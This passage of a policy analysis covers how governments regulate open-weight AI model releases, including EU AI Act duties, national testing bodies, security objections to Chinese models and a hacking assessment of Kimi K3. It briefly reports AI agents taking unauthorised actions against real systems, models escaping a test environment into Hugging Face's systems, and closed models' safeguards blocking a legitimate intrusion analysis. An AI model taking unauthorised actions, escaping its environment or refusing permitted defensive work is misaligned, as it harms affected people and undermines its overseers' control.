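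The government also needs people who can test models and a rule for what counts as failing. Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer may safely publish an advanced model, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Once an open-weight model is published, they can test it without permission, but it is too late to stop publication.

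To regulate releases, a government needs authority over the developer, including the power to demand access, delay a release and punish a refusal. It has this authority most clearly over companies based in its territory. It can also claim authority over foreign companies that want to sell there, but this works better if its market is large.

Finally, a government needs a way to act once people have copied the weights. It can order domestic websites to remove the files and forbid domestic companies to use them, but it can't retrieve the copies. An effective restriction therefore has to apply before publication, when a state without a frontier developer has the least authority.

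The table shows how far five jurisdictions get, mainly on the evidence of Schwab and colleagues.

| Requirement | EU | South Korea | UK | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in binding law | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26, plus two other tests | No | No | No |
| Public testing body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding duties on model developers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
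| Power to have a model withdrawn | Yes, but copies remain | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

All five have a testing body, so most of the failures come at the legal steps.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of their twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They coded each provision on general-purpose AI, the legal term for models that can do many different tasks, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used language models to help find and translate provisions, a researcher checked each one, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

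Only 85 of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, or 22 per cent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no such provisions of their own, although EU law binds two of them, France and Germany.

The 22 per cent figure slightly understates the strength of current rules, because the 382 provisions include some from bills that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria haven't passed. But few of the binding provisions have much to do with releasing models. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid an ability, such as resisting shutdown. About a fifth of those 24 are binding. None of the prohibitions defines how capable a model must be for the prohibition to apply.

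Evaluation rules are weaker still. Only six of 136 provisions are binding, and two of those apply to the model's developer. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's framework law. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but the detailed results are probably more reliable, so South Korea seems to be an exception.

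Most of the rules also name a test but do not define a passing result. Only the EU's code of practice and the British institute's account of its methods call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Such tests are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help someone trying to build a bomb.

Of 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, 113 existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. A bank supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model, but it has no power over what a developer such as Moonshot AI publishes. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

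These results cover legal authority, not whether the bodies have enough money or skilled staff. The data have no category for open-weight models and exclude defence and national security, where a government may have unpublished powers over a dangerous model.

### How EU law treats open models

The EU comes closest to meeting all the requirements. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, typically those trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm on a large scale. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate other models as carrying systemic risk.

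Open models are exempt from some duties. The table follows the Act's 2024 text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Exempt | Applies |
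| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

According to Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, the exemptions for open models don't cover the duties on copyright and training data, because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data a developer used. An open licence is also not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk.

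The exemption therefore gives up very little control over releases. Developers of closed models below the threshold don't have to carry out the tests in the last row either, and the law treats open and closed models alike above it. Switzerland's Apertus, at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, would be about a third below the threshold.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May says a licence fails the Commission's test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The licences of Llama 2 and Cohere's recent models would therefore probably fail. To qualify, the developer also must not charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

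Teams that adapt someone else's model usually don't take on any of the developer's duties. Under the same guidelines, a team may count as a developer if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean training on another 5 trillion, about fifty times as many as the Swallow team used to adapt Llama 2. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes a separate exemption for finished AI systems released under free licences, which doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited systems.

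### What the EU can do about a release

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, and it can require a developer to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Google's parent company at more than €9 billion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail.

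*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A closed developer can comply by switching off its service in Europe, but a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it, so the AI Office may learn of a model months before release. But the rules for general-purpose models don't require the developer to wait for approval. If it publishes the weights before the office has finished asking questions, a later fine can't undo the release and can at best deter other companies.

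The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, reflects this difference between open and closed models. It bans AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source. Similarly, Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release instead of monitoring afterwards.

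The code also includes a commitment not to proceed with a model in some cases where people might lose control of it. This is the closest thing to a release restriction that Schwab and colleagues found, but it applies only to companies that sign the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, but Meta, the largest source of base models for government projects, had not. Meta still has to obey the Act, and can expect more requests for information than the signatories.

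The EU probably has the least power over a foreign start-up that gives its model away, because such a company may have no European income or property to lose. If its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the company also doesn't need a representative whom the EU's AI Office could contact.

### South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom

South Korea's framework law and its implementing decree, which took effect in January 2026, require AI companies to assess and manage risks. The decree's class of most advanced models covers only those that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, perform at the state of the art and could cause severe harm. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside this class but would still face the EU's strictest duties.

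The threshold is also far above the computation used to train the country's own large models. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training SK Telecom's A.X K1 took at most about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Schwab and colleagues mention no special treatment for open models, but a Korean firm would hardly need an exemption from duties with such a high threshold. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on further rules for models above the threshold.

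None of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there often treat a ministry's guidance as an order. A June 2026 guideline requires firms that sell generative AI to the government to have it tested before use and again after major updates. Foreign developers that want Japanese contracts have a good reason to comply, but those that only publish weights and sell nothing to Japan do not.

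India's nine documents contain twenty provisions. The only binding document is a set of rules for online platforms from February 2026. A platform that ignores them can lose its protection from liability for what users post. India's general AI guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own. Neither the rules nor the guidelines require a developer to test a model before publishing it.

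In the United Kingdom, all twelve binding provisions are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Britain had no framework for advanced open-weight models but expected an AI bill that year. More than a year later, Britain still has no general AI law.

### Who can test the models

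No official figures seem to allow a fair comparison of the national institutes' budgets and staff. The best evidence concerns the AI Office. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and the supply of independent experts who could help as smaller still. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The July amendments direct the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but also give the office more AI systems to supervise.

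Contractors can fill some of the gap. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help the office assess the risk that people lose control of AI. This is one of five kinds of risk for which the office has sought outside help.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing. It measures models' dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards and studies how much they help people do harm. But its work shows how difficult such testing is. In August 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people. It also tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to change or withhold one.

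Canada and Japan have also built testing bodies before imposing any duties on developers. Canada plans to expand its institute, and its national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

### Whether a lack of capacity explains the lack of restrictions

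A shortage of experts does not seem to be the main reason for light rules on releases. The United Kingdom has a strong testing body but light rules, and the EU gave its AI Office broad powers before the office had enough staff to use them.

The countries with the most ambitious bills also count against this explanation. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted laws that would require developers to assess risks, test models and report incidents, although Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are in the lower half of Schwab and colleagues' ranking of countries by economic weight, computing resources and similar measures. This is only moderate evidence, because drafting a bill takes far fewer people than enforcing one. But the obstacles in Chile seem to be political. One expert said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text, and the administration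 that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Lack of authority explains more of this limited capacity, though it is partly a choice. The UK Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the power to demand access to models, just as it made foreign social media companies subject to British online safety law. The EU claims authority over any developer that places a model on its market. Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer would lose much less by leaving Kenya than by leaving the EU.

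Even full legal authority might achieve little, because a ban in one country doesn't stop publication elsewhere. If only Britain banned Moonshot AI's next Kimi model, British banks and hospitals would comply and lose the use of it, while criminals could download it from a foreign site. The ban would make Britain safer only if it led Moonshot not to publish the model anywhere.

The EU has a better chance of changing a developer's decision worldwide, but researchers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Others reply that the EU code calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that adapting a model separately for each market is expensive. The second argument seems stronger for open weights, because a downloaded file can cross borders. A developer that adds safeguards for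 Europe would probably publish the same version for everyone, although users can remove many safeguards by retraining the model.

Fear of losing investment could also explain light rules. The Canadian expert said the country prefers to regulate sector by sector because it prioritises commercialising AI. South Korea's high threshold suits its national firms, and Mistral's access to the French government during the AI Act negotiations is also consistent with this explanation. Schwab and colleagues note that jurisdictions with larger AI industries tend to choose voluntary rules, but they can't tell whether one causes the other. The EU and South Korea have both AI industries and binding rules, so having an industry to protect doesn't always prevent regulation.

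Relations with Washington may add to this reluctance. Governments that asked in June 2026 to regain access to American models have a reason not to threaten the companies that make them. Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile for similar reasons.

A shortage of experts therefore looks like a minor cause. It will matter more in the EU, where the AI Office may be unable to use its powers fully. Elsewhere, a government would probably act the same way whether it expected a restriction to fail or feared that it would harm the country's AI industry, so the current evidence can't separate these two motives well.

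### The case for light rules

Leicht thinks that middle powers were never likely to constrain frontier developers through domestic law, and that trying is now counterproductive. He recommends regulating how people use AI instead. Schwab and colleagues find that most of the twenty jurisdictions already regulate use, and they warn against treating this as a failed attempt to regulate models.

This approach is practical because governments can enforce rules on hospitals, banks and ministries even when they can't enforce them on developers, and existing supervisors know these institutions well. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, although the guidance isn't formally law. In Chile, a recommendation from the consumer agency was enough to get chatbots on commercial websites to identify themselves as AI, according to another expert.

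Regulating use is also a sensible response to most open models that middle powers publish, because these models add little to what anyone can already download. A ban on Italy's Minerva would deprive Italian researchers of a useful model and do almost nothing to stop misuse.

The argument is much weaker for a frontier model with dangerous abilities. No regulator supervises a criminal group running its own copy, and the group doesn't apply for a licence. Developers determine some dangers during training, such as whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and rules for banks or hospitals apply too late to change them. Existing reporting rules can also miss new kinds of failure, because a company may have no duty to report harm from a model unless it involves a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment.

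Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments could give their testing bodies' findings some legal effect without waiting for an international agreement. A government could, for example, refuse to buy any product built on a model that failed its testing body's evaluation. The threat of lost sales might persuade the developer of a closed model to fix the problem, while the rule would at least keep a failed open-weight model out of ministries and public hospitals.

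## Security objections inside these governments

Officials who test AI models or protect government networks are often warier of open-weight models than the ministries that fund these models. They raise two objections, which people tend to treat as one. The first is that criminals or hostile states could misuse any sufficiently capable open-weight model, because they can remove its safeguards and nobody can undo the release. The second is that models from an unfriendly country, in practice China, might contain hidden flaws or political bias, or send users' data abroad. A government can largely meet the second objection by using an open model from a domestic developer it trusts, but that doesn't prevent misuse.

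### What a trusted domestic model solves

People who distrust Chinese models may have several different worries. In *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, Ferrari (2026) distinguishes censorship and manipulation, which a developer builds in during training, from security weaknesses, which are a matter of quality. Someone can also tamper with a copy of the model later, on its way to the user. Data exposure depends mainly on who runs the model.

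| Worry | Government runs a Chinese model itself | Government runs a trusted domestic open model |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Solved if the software around the model can't contact outside servers | Solved on the same condition |
| Political bias | Remains, though retraining can reduce it | Mostly solved, unless the model learned from a Chinese one |
| Deliberately hidden behaviour | Remains | Unlikely, with the same exception |
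| Accidental security flaws | Remain | Remain, but the developer is within reach |
| Tampered copies | Possible | Less likely if the developer delivers the files directly |
| Misuse by criminals | Remains | Remains |

Retraining can greatly reduce political bias, as Thomson Reuters showed when it adapted Qwen. It is less reliable for removing hidden behaviour, because a government that hasn't found the behaviour can't easily tell whether retraining removed it.

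Accidental flaws can be serious too. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators tried to persuade models to ignore their safeguards. A DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The result applies only to the DeepSeek versions tested. Domestic models also have weak points, such as the shared software that loads them. A flaw in a popular Hugging Face program let a malicious settings file run an attacker's code, regardless of who had made the model.

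The exception for models that learned from Chinese ones matters because many have. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, disclosed that it used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of its open-weight model Inkling. The Emirati K2-Think and some versions of Singapore's SEA-LION build on Qwen. A defence ministry therefore needs to know which model, if any, its national developer built on and whose output it trained on. A model trained from scratch on documented data, like Switzerland's Apertus, passes this check most easily.

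None of this helps against misuse. If the domestic model is weak, criminals will ignore it and download a better one from abroad. If it is strong, publishing it gives them another good model, and they can remove its safeguards even if the developer is domestic and the ministry trusts it.

### Bans on the app and limits on the weights

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, sets out the rival-state objection in detail in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) and rates the threat as high. The warning covers the use of DeepSeek's apps, website and API on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and important government systems, and the operators of those systems must take it into account. The government then banned DeepSeek's products from its employees' devices, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*.

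NÚKIB worries mainly about data, because the app stores what users type on servers in China, where a 2017 law obliges every organisation to support the intelligence services. The iPhone version also sent some information unencrypted. The agency adds that a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022.

The warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if their entire source code is public and open to analysis, and if they run locally with no way of contacting the company's servers. Charles University in Prague kept this exemption in its *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products*, which turned the warning into a ban for its staff. In its own *Warning*, CSIRT-MU, the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, cautions that a local installation can still leak data unless network rules block its outgoing connections.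 The weights are only numbers, so any leak would come through the software that runs them.

This exemption addresses data exposure but does little about hidden flaws. If Chinese law can make DeepSeek hand over data, it might also make the company train harmful behaviour into a model. Public source code is little protection, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code. NÚKIB also describes a 2021 rule that requires Chinese manufacturers to report security flaws to their government within two days and forbids them to tell foreigners. If the rule covers open models, Beijing could learn of a weakness in a model on a Czech server before the server's operator did.

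By April 2025, NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, counted measures against DeepSeek's products in Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and some American states. Most applied to public employees' devices. In Italy and South Korea, the app also disappeared from app stores. Berlin's data protection commissioner later found that the app was sending users' data to China unlawfully, and reported it to Apple and Google for possible removal.

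Ferrari points out that the German, Italian and Australian measures all target the app because it sends data to China, which a model on the user's own hardware doesn't do. Limits on the weights themselves are much rarer. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* identifies only one, at the US Department of Energy, which in August 2025 extended its restriction to downloaded model files on its own systems. So a government can ban the DeepSeek app and still favour open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. The bans are evidence that the rival-state objection is common in middle powers, but they don't address misuse.

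### Who worries about misuse

The most detailed official version of the misuse objection is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The paper begins with the benefits of open weights, including private hosting and safety research that AISI does itself. But it warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI tested Chinese models, but the argument would apply equally to British ones.

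AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access to it can find and fix weaknesses before an open model with weaker safeguards catches up. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a longer simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The real gap may be slightly smaller than these tests show, because AISI did not tune the open models for them.

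This preparation time is less useful to many middle powers than to Britain or the United States. Singapore's government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, so it could not use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. A narrower gap still harms such a country, because attackers get better tools sooner and its defenders have had no early access to help them prepare.

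The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, has warned about capable models in general. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its March 2026 finding that the best public model could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best model completed barely a sixth as many steps. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect.

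In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, called for "strong safeguards, real-time oversight" and plans for the unexpected, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026). He was responding to incidents with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer of an open-weight model would struggle to meet that standard because it can't oversee copies run by other people, though Whitehouse did not draw that conclusion.

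The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is Canada's best-known commentator on these risks. He led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a British government department published. The report is scientific advice to governments, not Canadian policy. A few months later, the Canadian government signed the G7 text in favour of openness. Official concern about misuse of open weights is therefore best documented in Britain.

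### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability between those dates and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asks it to turn each one into a working attack. It tracks how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The second, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table includes the top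 American models' average on the overall score, taken from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

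K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for it, but still well short of the best closed models. Its score of 32 per cent came entirely from partial progress, since it never achieved full code execution. It did complete the whole network attack once, which only closed models had done before. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

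The institutes call their results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models. K3 also had only ten attempts at the network attack, and a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It started with access to the simulated network, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. K3 could therefore attack a small, badly defended company, but the test doesn't show that it could break into a bank.

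The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal would face those safeguards when using an American model but few obstacles with K3, so the difference in what criminals could use the models to do is probably smaller than the table suggests. The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot served it, but once people had the weights, they could train it further for hacking, which might raise its scores.

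### Added risk and the choice of baseline

Defenders of open release often reply that only the risk a model adds beyond existing tools should count. If a criminal can already do the same damage with a search engine or an older model, they argue, withholding the new one won't prevent it.

One way to express this is to suppose that attackers make n₀ attempts a year with existing tools and succeed with probability q₀, and that a new model changes these to n₁ and q₁. The number of successful attacks it adds is

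n₁ × q₁ − n₀ × q₀.

In a hypothetical case, attackers make 1,000 attempts before a model is released, and 1 per cent succeed. After the release they make 3,000 attempts and 1.5 per cent succeed, so successful attacks rise from 10 to 45. They would still have risen to 30 if the success rate had stayed at 1 per cent. A model can therefore add a lot of risk just by making attacks cheaper, and so more frequent. In AISI's simulated attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

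The argument is sound in principle, but much depends on which existing tools form the baseline. K3 could carry out several more steps of the network attack than GLM-5.2. It added no new ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it could be used without their safeguards and monitoring. Moonshot uses the best closed models as its baseline. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said in October it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a company can publish almost anything that a closed developer has already surpassed. AISI would count the loss of safeguards as an added risk.

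Using the latest open model as the baseline has a different weakness. The baseline moves with every release, so each new model may add little risk compared with the one before while the total risk grows quickly. A government that wanted to use the added-risk test would do better to fix a baseline, such as what a person with a given level of skill could do in January 2026, and measure every later model against it.

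### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders also need capable models, and closed ones are sometimes unsuitable. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on cyber security with their safeguards off broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company.

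A government agency in Seoul or Canberra might face the same problem during an attack, and Washington could also restrict its access to the closed model. Closed developers could reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. But the June cut-off showed that foreign defenders can lose such access at short notice.

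One good case doesn't show that openness helps defenders more than attackers overall. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that it does and gives biology as the hardest case. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. In cyber security, defenders can often fix a flaw within days, although many organisations take far longer. The balance probably differs by field, which weakens any argument that open weights are safe, or dangerous, in general.

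Closed models are abused too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into trying to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Closed access did not prevent the campaign, but it let Anthropic detect it. Moonshot could not detect such a campaign if Kimi K3 were running on the group's own computers.

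Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* accepts that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models, and argues for testing both open and closed models. This seems better than dismissing concerns about open models because closed ones have been abused.

### The industry letters of July 2026

American companies publicly made several of these arguments the day after the K3 assessment, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. It also called for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated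 harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky because nobody can recall open weights, and copies will already have spread widely by then.

The letter started with 25 signatories, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. More than 200 had signed by the time Microsoft posted a longer version. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they mostly offer closed models.

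Most of the prominent signatories had something to gain. Forlini (2026) observes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, gets cheaper inputs and more control. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may mainly have feared a precedent for the government deciding which models companies can offer. Hugging Face distributes open models, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to the organisations that use them.

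Signatories from middle powers included France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, both among the first 25. Canada's Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and Germany's SAP and Siemens appear on the longer list. These firms had reason to lobby a foreign government, since an American restriction could affect what they can publish or use. Their signatures are evidence of what they want, but don't indicate the views of security agencies in Paris or Tokyo.

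Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position on 27 July. Amodei opposed banning open models but wanted tighter controls on chips for China, stronger testing of all models and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on American models' output. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and loses business to free ones. A day later, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so a company's signature on one letter is a poor guide to what its researchers worry about.

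### What the objections have changed

Rules for officials' devices have changed the most. The Czech warning led to a government ban within days, and at least nine other jurisdictions had already restricted DeepSeek's products. These measures caused little disruption, since civil servants who lose the DeepSeek app can use another chatbot. They hardly affected open weights, and the Czech exemption even gives a ministry that wants to use DeepSeek a reason to download the model.

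Even the objection to using models from a rival state may be weakening. *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, a July news agency report in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes early suspicions of Chinese models as "somewhat fading" after Washington restricted access to American ones. A government that has just lost access to a trusted ally's model may worry less about where a model comes from if it can keep using it.

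Testing has also expanded. AISI now measures leading open models against closed ones and publishes the results. Its work with CAISI on K3 gave other governments figures they could not easily have produced themselves. According to JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, the European Commission's cyber security plan combines stronger model testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate. This approach would let security officials influence which open models public bodies use without opposing open models in general.

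There is much less evidence that the objections have changed decisions about release. According to Forkast, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as planned. Four days earlier, two governments' testers had reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking. No middle power seems to have withheld one of its own models because of such warnings. Most of these models are too far behind the frontier for the misuse objection to apply. Britain's Lumen may be capable enough for it to apply if the project succeeds, but its backers don't appear to have given security as the reason for keeping it closed.

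Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about hacking from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* had named careful selection of training data as one of the two most important safeguards for open models, along with audits that give testers full access. In AISI's joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, models trained on data filtered to remove harmful text resisted malicious retraining more than ten times better than models with defences added after training. Moonshot may have been following such research, but it announced the change eight days after Beijing proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, and those proposed controls probably concerned it more.

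The filtering had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5 for a similar version without the precautions, and still beat K3. Moonshot released the weights in November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier one, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Washington had withdrawn Mythos 5 and one other model from foreign users in June on security grounds, and five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability on these tests.

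## Open models in international negotiations

No single government can stop a foreign developer from publishing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an effective release restriction would probably need an international agreement. Since 2023, governments have negotiated joint texts on AI at four summits and in groups such as the G7. None of them requires developers to do anything before publishing weights. But the wording on open models and severe risks has changed a lot, and a few drafts and speeches show what the host governments wanted.

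| Text | Host | Who joined | Open models | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Not in the passages on risk | Misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Not in the passages on risk | Promise to define thresholds |
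| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 64 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | Praised | Praise for earlier summits, no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 91 signatories, including the US, UK and China | Praised "where appropriate" | General language on security |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | France | All members, including the US | Praised, with security caveats | Dual-use concerns |
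| APEC ministers, July 2026 | China | All members, including the US | Encouraged if secure | Scams, data breaches and deliberate misuse |

### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley Park, governments including France and India agreed that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Transformer's *Leaked* quotes this passage and a more specific one from Seoul. Governments there agreed to identify when the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations" and which abilities could create such a risk. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

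Sixteen companies, including Mistral, Naver, Cohere, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, also made voluntary commitments in Seoul. Each promised not to deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below certain thresholds. Keeping that promise would mean withholding the model's weights, so the promise is the closest thing to a release restriction in the summit record. But it applies only to the companies that made it, and each company sets its own thresholds.

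### France and the Paris statement

The French government wanted a broader summit. In November 2024 it sent its EU partners a note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the EU, 2024), that named "open and inclusive AI" as one of three priorities. The main product under that priority was a platform to help countries build AI capacity. France also gave open-source tools against cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what the summit could produce. The note acknowledged malicious use as a concern but didn't mention the thresholds promised in Seoul.

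The final statement committed its signatories to solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The last five words leave each country free to restrict open models under its own laws. The signatories also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity.

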